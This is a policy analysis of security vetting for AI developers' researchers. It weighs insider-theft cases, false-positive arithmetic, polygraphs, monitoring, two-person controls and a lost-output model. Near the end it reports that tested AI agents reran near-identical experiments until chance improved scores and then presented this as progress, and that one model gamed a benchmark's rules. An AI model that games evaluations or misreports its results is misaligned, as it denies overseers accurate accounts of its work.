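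Lin can start as soon as she passes the vetting. To hire Zhao, the developer must file a new visa petition and certify in it whether he needs an export licence. If it concludes that he doesn't, he can start once the visa rules allow. If the servers expose controlled chip technology, he may have to wait months, and the developer must find him other work or hold the job open. The delay gives the company a practical reason to prefer Lin, even if it would trust either of them with the weights.

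Lin could lose her advantage over Zhao in two ways. She will probably become eligible for citizenship in 2029, and if she does not apply within six months, 1324b will stop protecting her. If the government required a Top Secret clearance for access to model weights before she naturalised, the developer would have to move both her and Zhao to other work, however well they had done in its own vetting.

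## What vetting catches and what it misses

Developers that accept the refusals, delays and resignations estimated above do so to stop theft by insiders. Agencies don't publish how many spies their vetting has stopped, and nobody can count those the questionnaire deterred from applying. The best available test is to take known insider cases and ask whether an investigation like the one for a Top Secret clearance would probably have prevented them. This test somewhat understates how well vetting works, because the public hears about people who got through and rarely about those who didn't.

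### The recorder at OpenAI

FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room around 30 September, about two days after someone put it there. Alfozan had worked at the company since July 2025 and was not authorized to enter the room.

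The rest of the case against Alfozan comes mostly from a prosecutors' memo asking the court to keep him in jail. A member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI project, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), and he allegedly replied that he would not leave until his OpenAI stock vested. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

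Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, saying "there is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors say their investigation is not finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). He has not stood trial, so any lesson from his case is provisional.

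Alfozan's career would have raised little concern. *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a LinkedIn profile that lists study at MIT and Berkeley and work at Meta. A clearance-style questionnaire would also have asked about contacts with foreign officials. The memo describes frequent messages with the royal throughout 2025 and 2026, so some may predate his job at OpenAI. A reviewer would have had good reason to ask more if he had listed the contact, but a private company would have had no lawful way to read his messages if he had left it out. The memo dates only one recruiting message, from May 2026, ten months after he joined. By then, only a duty to report such approaches could have revealed it.

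A government clearance requirement would have excluded Alfozan because he is not a citizen, but a rule aimed at foreign persons might not have. The Yemeni news site Al-Montasaf calls him a permanent resident of the United States, citing unnamed reports, in an Arabic story titled *Former OpenAI engineer accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2026). That evidence is thin, but if it is right, Alfozan was a US person under export law and would have kept his access under an order like the one Anthropic received in June.

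### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied to a personal cloud account more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large models. He founded a company in China while still working for Google and moved the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

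In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, but left the trade-secret convictions in place. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He then sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing.

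The Ding case supports monitoring employees more than screening them at hiring, though people who favour strict vetting often cite it. When Google hired him in 2019, there was no theft for investigators to find and probably no Chinese start-up. A citizenship rule would have excluded him, but also every other non-citizen Google hired. Checks on outside jobs and foreign business ties, or a block on uploads to personal accounts, could have exposed him in 2022 or 2023.

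### Citizens, and thefts for American competitors

Chenguang Gong, an engineer in southern California, is a citizen of both the United States and China. He transferred more than 3,600 files from a research site that developed missile-detection technology, and a court sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. A rule against foreign nationals would have missed him. An investigation with access to intelligence files might have caught him, since he admitted that he had applied for years to Chinese state programmes that recruit scientists.

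Twitter had a similar problem with Saudi Arabia a decade ago. In 2019, prosecutors charged two former employees with passing users' personal data to Saudi officials, who had cultivated them after Twitter hired them. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi national, fled the United States before he could be arrested. A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, in 2022.

| Person | Would a citizens-only rule have excluded him? | Would an investigation at hiring have stopped him? | What else might have? |
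|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan (alleged) | Yes | Possibly, if he had disclosed the Saudi contact | A locked conference room |
| Ding | Yes | Probably not | Limits on uploads, checks on outside work |
| Gong | No | Possibly, with intelligence files | Limits on bulk copying |
| Alzabarah (alleged) | Yes | Probably not | Fewer staff able to see user data |
| Abouammo | No | Probably not | Fewer staff able to see user data |

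In the trade-secret suits between AI companies, the alleged beneficiary is usually another American company. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before he left for a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to hire xAI staff for trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. In early 2026 a judge dismissed that suit but allowed xAI to amend it. Questions about foreign relatives would not have helped here, because the engineer's alleged motive was a better job nearby. Such cases still matter for national security, because a method that spreads across several companies gives a foreign service more places to steal it from.

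### Spies who held clearances

The US government has vetted people for security clearances since the 1940s, and some of those it cleared have done enormous damage. Aldrich Ames, an American-born CIA officer whose father had also worked for the agency, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 because he was short of money. He identified nearly all of the CIA's best Soviet sources, at least ten of whom were executed, before he was arrested in 1994. Edward Snowden, also born in the US, was a National Security Agency contractor with a Top Secret clearance when he copied a huge number of classified files and gave some to journalists in 2013. He acted out of political conviction. A government review later faulted his most recent background investigation for not following up problems in his past.

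The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research group, has studied such people for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), by Katherine Herbig, covers 209 people who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2015. PERSEREC's studies found that:

- about two-thirds volunteered to a foreign government, and the rest were recruited by a foreign service, friends or relatives
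- about a quarter had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce, in the months before they started
- roughly four in five of those who began before 1990 were native-born citizens, compared with about two in three of those who began later

Interviews with imprisoned spies in Project Slammer, an intelligence-community study, suggest that few took their jobs intending to spy. Ana Montes, a well-known exception, was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and her vetting failed to detect it. More often, a loyal employee changed years after passing. An investigation at hiring can find debts or past dishonesty that make such a change more likely, but it can't detect a decision the person hasn't made yet.

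The native-born majority among cleared spies does not prove that birthplace is irrelevant, although opponents of vetting sometimes cite it as proof. Only citizens can be cleared, and most citizens are native-born, so native-born citizens would form the majority of cleared spies even if naturalised citizens were several times as likely to spy. If, for example, naturalised citizens had held a tenth of clearances after 1990 but accounted for a third of the spies, each would have been about four or five times as likely to spy as a native-born colleague.

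The risk for either group would still have been very small. PERSEREC's 209 cases average about three a year, and roughly four million Americans have held clearances in recent years, which works out to less than one known spy per million cleared people per year. Counting undetected spies would raise the rate, perhaps by a lot, but it would probably still be small.

### Why most people who fail are innocent

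AI developers may attract more spies than the average government office, so suppose one in a thousand of their researchers works for a foreign state. Several developers with 5,000 researchers between them would then employ five spies. If an investigation catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly rejects 5 percent of everyone else (the central refusal rate used earlier for US-born staff), it would find four of the five spies and reject about 250 innocent people.

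The general formula is

**share of rejected people who are spies = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)**

where *p* is the share of spies among the staff, *s* is the share of spies whom the check catches and *f* is the share of innocent people it rejects. Here the result is 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.04995), or 1.6 percent. More than 98 of every 100 people rejected would have done nothing wrong. An 80 percent success rate also looks very generous given how many spies change after they are hired. If only one of the five was already a spy at the time of the investigation, it would catch 0.8 of a spy on average, for the same 250 innocent people.

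A citizenship rule is also a screening test, and the table compares it with the others. The comparison assumes, as before, that 49 percent of researchers are not citizens, including four of the five spies.

| Test applied to 5,000 researchers, five of them spies | Spies removed | Innocent people removed | Innocent people per spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens-only rule | 4 | 2,446 | 612 |
| Investigation with 5% wrongly rejected | 4 | 250 | 62 |
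| Same, but only one spy was active at hiring | 0.8 | 250 | 312 |
| Investigation with 1% wrongly rejected | 4 | 50 | 12 |
| Investigation with 5% flagged, then a second review | 3.2 | 25 | 8 |

The citizenship rule loses by far the most talent for each spy it removes, even though the assumption about where the spies are favours it. Its one advantage over the others is that it also excludes non-citizens who would have changed sides later.

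The last row, the most important for policy design, assumes that a second, independent review catches 80 percent of the remaining spies and clears 90 percent of the innocent people. With this second review, a worrying answer leads to a conversation or a closer look at the file, and the person loses access only if the concern remains. The arithmetic is optimistic in one respect, because two reviewers who both worry about a candidate's parents in Shanghai are not independent. The second reviewer should therefore look for different evidence, such as unexplained money or signs that the person has lied.

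These figures count only people, not how much damage a spy could do. A developer could reasonably give up 62 researchers to remove one spy who would otherwise have taken the weights of its best model, but that would be hard to justify if the spy could have taken only a few minor documents. The losses also fall sharply when the policy covers fewer people. Among 100 staff with weight access, the same investigation would wrongly reject about five, and the developer could move them to other research. For each false alarm, it would then lose part of a researcher's work and some goodwill, and the researcher might resign.

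### Polygraphs

Lie detectors are the part of clearance vetting with the best scientific review. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, examined 57 studies and concluded that polygraphs can separate lies from truth about a specific event at rates well above chance, though well below perfection, when the people tested have no training in beating the test. Screening questions such as "Have you ever given secrets to a foreign power?" are much vaguer, and few of the studies tested them. The committee judged the polygraph too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening their staff.

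The committee's main reason was the arithmetic above. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than it expected in practice. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten, 1,606 people would fail, of whom 1,598 would be innocent. If they set it to limit false alarms, only 41 would fail, but eight spies would pass.

In actual cases, polygraphs have both missed spies and helped catch them. Ames passed two while spying, and Montes passed one. A poor result on a routine test in 1995 helped lead investigators to Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who was selling secrets to Russia. The committee accepted that polygraphs may also deter some spies and frighten others into confessing, but found little good evidence of how often. Federal law bars most private employers from routine polygraph testing anyway, so developers that run their own vetting lose little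 by going without it.

### Watching people after they are hired

Most of the spies above changed after their employers had vetted them, which is a reason to put more effort into the years after vetting. Known spies often left signs. A colleague of Ames reported in 1989 that Ames had become suspiciously rich, and a colleague of Montes voiced suspicions about her in 1996. Investigators arrested each of them about five years after the warning. Jack Teixeira, an airman with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023 after superiors had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his work. Air Force inspectors later found that some of those superiors had deliberately not reported everything they knew.

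In all three cases someone noticed, but the institution was too slow or too timid to act. A developer that buys monitoring software without deciding who must respond to an alert, and how quickly, would probably repeat the mistake.

Monitoring works best when it covers the periods when theft is most likely. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which collects insider cases, found that more than half of the employees who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within a month of resigning. Ding's case and xAI's account of its former engineer both fit this pattern. A developer can review the recent downloads of everyone who resigns, whatever their nationality, and remove their access to sensitive files on the day they give notice.

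False alarms do much less harm in monitoring than in vetting. A researcher who triggers an alert by copying a large dataset can usually explain it in five minutes and keep her job. But monitoring can drive people away if it reaches into their private lives or falls mainly on Chinese staff. Alerts based on what people do with the company's files avoid most of that problem, and they would catch a citizen as readily as a foreigner.

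### Access limits and two-person approval

Technical controls compare well with vetting because they don't require a developer to decide who is trustworthy. If one researcher in a thousand is a spy, vetting that catches 80 percent of spies lowers the chance that any given person with access is a spy to about one in 5,000. If copying the weights instead requires two people, the chance that two people chosen at random are both spies is one in a million, and the developer doesn't have to reject anyone.

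That figure overstates how well the two-person rule works. Spies don't choose their partners at random, a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it, and a hacker who controls two accounts needs no human accomplice. Even if such weaknesses made the rule a hundred times less effective, the risk would be one in 10,000, still half the risk that remains after vetting alone. Combining the two measures would lower the risk further, since a vetted pair is safer than an unvetted one.

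The National Security Agency reached a similar view after Edward Snowden used his broad access as a system administrator to copy classified files. It introduced a two-person rule for administrators, and its director announced plans to cut their number by about 90 percent, mostly by automating their work. The administrators had already passed some of the strictest vetting in the world, but the agency still decided that too many of them had too much access.

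The main drawbacks of these controls are slower work and more software to build, but they don't exclude researchers because of where they were born. They also fit the known cases at technology companies better than vetting does. Limits on uploads would have obstructed Ding, and a lock on the conference room might have stopped whoever planted the recorder at OpenAI.

Two kinds of insider remain. One is the researcher who carries algorithmic insights in her head. Vetting is one of the few defences against her, though a weak one if she decides to talk only after she has been vetted. The other is the engineer who builds or administers the controls and could quietly create an exception for herself. At most developers such engineers are a small group, so intelligence-grade vetting of all of them would drive away few researchers. Vetting would also be hardest to replace with technical controls in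 their case.

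## A worked estimate for a developer with 1,000 researchers

One formula calculates lost researcher-months from the shares of staff who are ineligible, who wait and who leave. A researcher-month is one person's normal output for a month.

**researcher-months lost = N × [c(1 − r)H + (1 − c)qH + (1 − c)(1 − q)(1 − f)t]**

- *N* is the number of people the developer vets
- *c* is the share who cannot get clearance
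- *r* is the share of their output the developer keeps by moving them to other work
- *q* is the share of eligible staff who leave or refuse
- *t* is the wait for a decision, in months
- *f* is the share of output that people keep while they wait
- *H* is the period the estimate covers, in months

Suppose, as an illustration, that a developer vets all 1,000 of its researchers and measures the lost work over two years. If 40 percent are ineligible and do half as much in their new jobs, 400 people lose 12 months of work each, or 4,800 researcher-months in total. If 5 percent of the other 600 resign, 30 people lose 24 months each, or 720. The remaining 570 wait eight months at half their usual output, losing four months each, or 2,280. The total loss is 7,800 of 24,000 researcher-months, or 32.5 percent. Under the same assumptions, vetting only 100 researchers would lose 780 researcher-months,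 or 3.25 percent of the 24,000.

The value of *r* must account for resignations, because a researcher who is moved to duller work may quit and then contributes nothing. If half of the ineligible staff resign and the rest keep half their output, *r* is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. The formula assumes that every departure happens on the first day and that the developer never fills the empty posts, so it overstates the loss from resignations in the first year. It leaves out any extra resignations in the second year.

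### Three policies compared

The same developer could require government clearances for everyone, require them only for the 100 people with weight access, or run its own graded vetting with no citizenship rule. The graded version uses Just Security's three tiers, with those 100 people at the top, 700 who use unreleased models in the middle, and 200 at the bottom whose checks are too light to lose the developer much talent.

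The table gives a central value for each input and, in brackets, a range from the value that results in the least lost research to the value that results in the most.

| Input | Everyone, government | Weight access, government | Graded, top tier | Graded, middle tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People vetted (*N*) | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 700 |
| Cannot get clearance (*c*) | 53% (41–65) | 53% (41–65) | 12% (4–20) | 2% (1–5) |
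| Output kept after a move (*r*) | 25% (49–6) | 72% (92–48) | 72% (92–48) | 25% (49–6) |
| Eligible staff who leave (*q*) | 4% (2–11) | 4% (2–11) | 5% (2–14) | 1% (0.5–3) |
| Months of waiting (*t*) | 8 (5–12) | 8 (5–12) | 2 (1–4) | 0.5 (0.25–1) |
| Output kept while waiting (*f*) | 50% (70–30) | 80% (95–60) | 80% (95–60) | 50% (70–30) |

The ineligible share, the departure rates and the government waiting times come from the earlier estimates. The 12 percent for the top tier applies the earlier refusal rates to a staff that includes foreign nationals, treating them like naturalised citizens. The other numbers are judgements, which assume that a researcher without access to frontier research keeps about half her output and one without access to only the weights keeps about 80 percent. The private waiting times and all the middle-tier numbers are the weakest, because no developer has published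 such figures.

| Policy | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, government clearances | 6,200 (26%) | 11,800 (49%) | 18,200 (76%) |
| Weight access only, government clearances | 120 (0.5%) | 470 (2.0%) | 1,050 (4.4%) |
| Graded tiers, private vetting | 280 (1.2%) | 810 (3.4%) | 2,350 (9.8%) |

The low column assumes that every input goes well and the high column that every input goes badly, so the true figure is probably closer to the centre than either. Even so, the range for the first policy doesn't overlap with the ranges for the other two.

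Graded vetting takes more researcher time than the weight-access policy, although its checks are gentler, because it covers 800 people instead of 100. The top tier accounts for about 220 of the 810 researcher-months lost. The other 590 come from the 700 people in the middle tier, of whom 14 fail the review, about seven resign and the rest lose a week's work each. The developer could avoid most of the lost weeks by letting current staff keep working during the review. The advantage of graded vetting is that it also screens the people who know the developer's methods, whom the weight-access policy leaves out.

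The citizenship rule causes much of the loss when a policy covers everyone. If the developer vetted all 1,000 researchers itself, with the top tier's refusal rate, departures and waiting time, it would lose about 4,050 researcher-months (17 percent) instead of 11,800.

### Which input matters most

The next table shows the estimate for the policy of government clearances for everyone, with one input changed at a time and the others held at their central values.

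| Input changed | Loss at the best value | Loss at the worst value |
|---|---|---|
| Output kept after a move (*r*) | 8,700 | 14,200 |
| Share who cannot get clearance (*c*) | 10,200 | 13,400 |
| Months of waiting (*t*) | 11,100 | 12,700 |
| Output kept while waiting (*f*) | 11,100 | 12,500 |
| Eligible staff who leave (*q*) | 11,600 | 12,500 |

Apart from the number of people vetted, the result depends most on how much work ineligible staff can still do (*r*). This is even clearer for the weight-access policy, where changing *r* moves the loss from 220 to 780 researcher-months and no other input moves it by more than about 130. The wait for clearance happens once, while an ineligible researcher stays ineligible for years, although waiting times get far more public attention. Extending the estimate from two years to five would reduce the loss from clearing everyone only from 49 to 45 percent.

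Unfortunately, *r* is also one of the inputs with the least evidence behind it. The closest measurement is of computing power. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted its strongest class of models, Astra, to more secure research environments because early tests suggested that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but increased use on other models made up for about 85 percent of the drop, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers evidently found other uses for the chips quickly. The other work may have been less valuable, though, and a specialist is harder to reassign than a chip. A developer could get better evidence by moving a few volunteers off the weights for two months and comparing what they finish with what they finished before.

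### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but a few people can drive an important project. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei says that the core team for OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad was three people, and his colleague Noam Brown adds that it was mostly Wei. The three relied heavily on the teams that train and run OpenAI's models. If a developer required government clearances for everyone, there would be a 90 percent chance that at least one of three randomly chosen researchers was ineligible (1 − 0.47³). Under the weight-access policy, the chance would be about 15 percent, or higher if leading researchers are more likely than others to have weight access.

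Uneven talent makes the loss from vetting much less predictable, though it doesn't change the average loss if vetting excludes strong and weak researchers at the same rate. Strong researchers also get better offers elsewhere. Before adopting a policy, a developer should therefore work out what would happen to each of the 20 or so people whose loss would hurt it most.

The formula also leaves out people who never apply. If the developer hires 200 researchers a year, and a tenth of the candidates it wants turn it down because of vetting, it will be 40 people short after two years. Each would have worked for 12 months on average, so the loss is 480 researcher-months if the posts stay empty, about the same as the loss from the whole weight-access policy. It would be much smaller if the developer filled the posts with candidates who were nearly as good.

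The supply of candidates from China is already shrinking. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which continues MacroPolo's survey of NeurIPS authors, found that 69 percent of those with first degrees from China were working there in 2025, up from 57 percent in 2022. It attributes the change to a booming Chinese industry and tighter US visa rules. An estimate of the losses caused by vetting should exclude candidates the developer would have lost anyway.

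American immigration policy could also make each loss more expensive. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that immigration restrictions might hurt its recruitment. The government has proposed a fee of $103,265 on some H-1B petitions, which would raise the cost of replacing one foreign researcher with another. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports a plan to end the 60-day grace period during which foreign workers can stay in the country after losing a job. Without it, a researcher on a work visa who was dismissed for failing vetting would have almost no time to find another American employer.

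Finally, the formula leaves out what competitors gain. On the central estimate, requiring clearance for everyone would lead about 265 ineligible researchers to resign. Each resignation hurts the developer more if a direct competitor hires the researcher. Most of the 265 would not be a loss to the United States, however, because they would stay in the country. Using the earlier guesses about where such people go, about 27 would move abroad if other American developers could hire them, and about 80 if every American developer had the same rule. A company and a government could therefore agree on every input to the formula and still disagree about the policy.

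### From lost months to slower progress

Losing half the researcher-months does not mean making half the progress, because AI research also depends on computing power. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, cites a rough rule proposed by Ryan Greenblatt:

**speed of progress ≈ (speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45**

If every researcher worked at 51 percent of normal speed with the same computing power, progress would continue at about 69 percent of its old pace (0.51^0.55). By this rule, the 49 percent loss from clearing everyone would slow progress by about 31 percent, the graded tiers by about 2 percent and the weight-access policy by about 1 percent. These figures are probably too high, because the rule is about how fast each person works. Losing half the researchers usually does less harm than halving everyone's speed, since those who remain can drop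 the least promising projects and spend less time coordinating.

Economists disagree about whether more computing power could make up for missing people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, a number that is high when one can easily replace the other and close to zero when each is useless without the other. When computing power was measured as the total used for research, the elasticity was 2.58, so a developer could largely make up for a staff shortage by buying more of it. When it was measured as the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model, the elasticity was −0.10, which is effectively zero. The second measure fits frontier developers better because the experiments that matter most to them are very large, but the estimate is weak support for either policy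 because the result reverses when the measure changes.

### Whether AI agents make a lost researcher cheaper or dearer

AI agents already do much of the work that researchers used to do. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If agents can take over a missing researcher's work, replacing her costs a developer little more than the computing power to run them. If they mainly multiply what each person can do, the developer loses more than it used to when she is missing, because it also loses the work she would have directed agents to do.

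For now, most of the evidence favours the second view. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge results, and more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive. He acknowledges that some of the extra code may be padding and that colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling. At that rate, the 470 researcher-months lost under the weight-access policy would equal nearly 1,200 months of unaided work. The percentages in the tables would stay the same, because agents also multiply the output of everyone who remains.

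The best test of whether agents can replace the researcher who comes up with the ideas is from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving 3,000 GPU-hours each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method. The goal was to match the gains from a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of those gains, apparently by reusing older ideas, and Fable 5 did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then reported the results as progress, so people had to check everything. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also fell short of the published method, though they had probably seen it in training.

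A developer in 2026 therefore could not replace an inventive researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours and an agent. It would also need skilled people to catch misleading results, and vetting would remove some of those people. But Epoch tested only one method, and models do much better when someone else has defined the goal. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable beat the human record for training a small image classifier by 7.6 percent, although it also gamed the rules and people had to regrade its work. Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety with a fixed scoring system, and they closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers in a week.

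The division of labour between people and agents is also changing quickly. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had its models propose the next step. Its best model chose a better step than the human 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The sample favours the models because it includes only moments when the human made a mistake, but the improvement is real. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Even so, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

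Tasks that only people can do will limit the pace of research until agents can do them too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, assumes that people must do some tasks and treats tasks as complements, meaning that doing more of one is worth little without the others. As models improve, agents take over more tasks and people concentrate on the shrinking share that remains. In this model, a developer that is short of people gains less from cheap agents until that share becomes very small. The people doing those last tasks would mostly be senior researchers who choose projects and judge results. They also tend to know the most algorithmic insights, so a policy to protect insights would vet them first.

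Agents also affect *r*, the input that matters most. If a policy cut an ineligible researcher off from the company's agents, she would keep only about 40 percent of her output by Kwa's estimate (1 ÷ 2.5), even if her job stayed the same. She could recover much of the lost output with publicly available models, but she would lose the advantage of the unreleased ones. The weight-access policy avoids this problem because she can still instruct the company's best agents through an interface, provided that they cannot reach the weights on her behalf.
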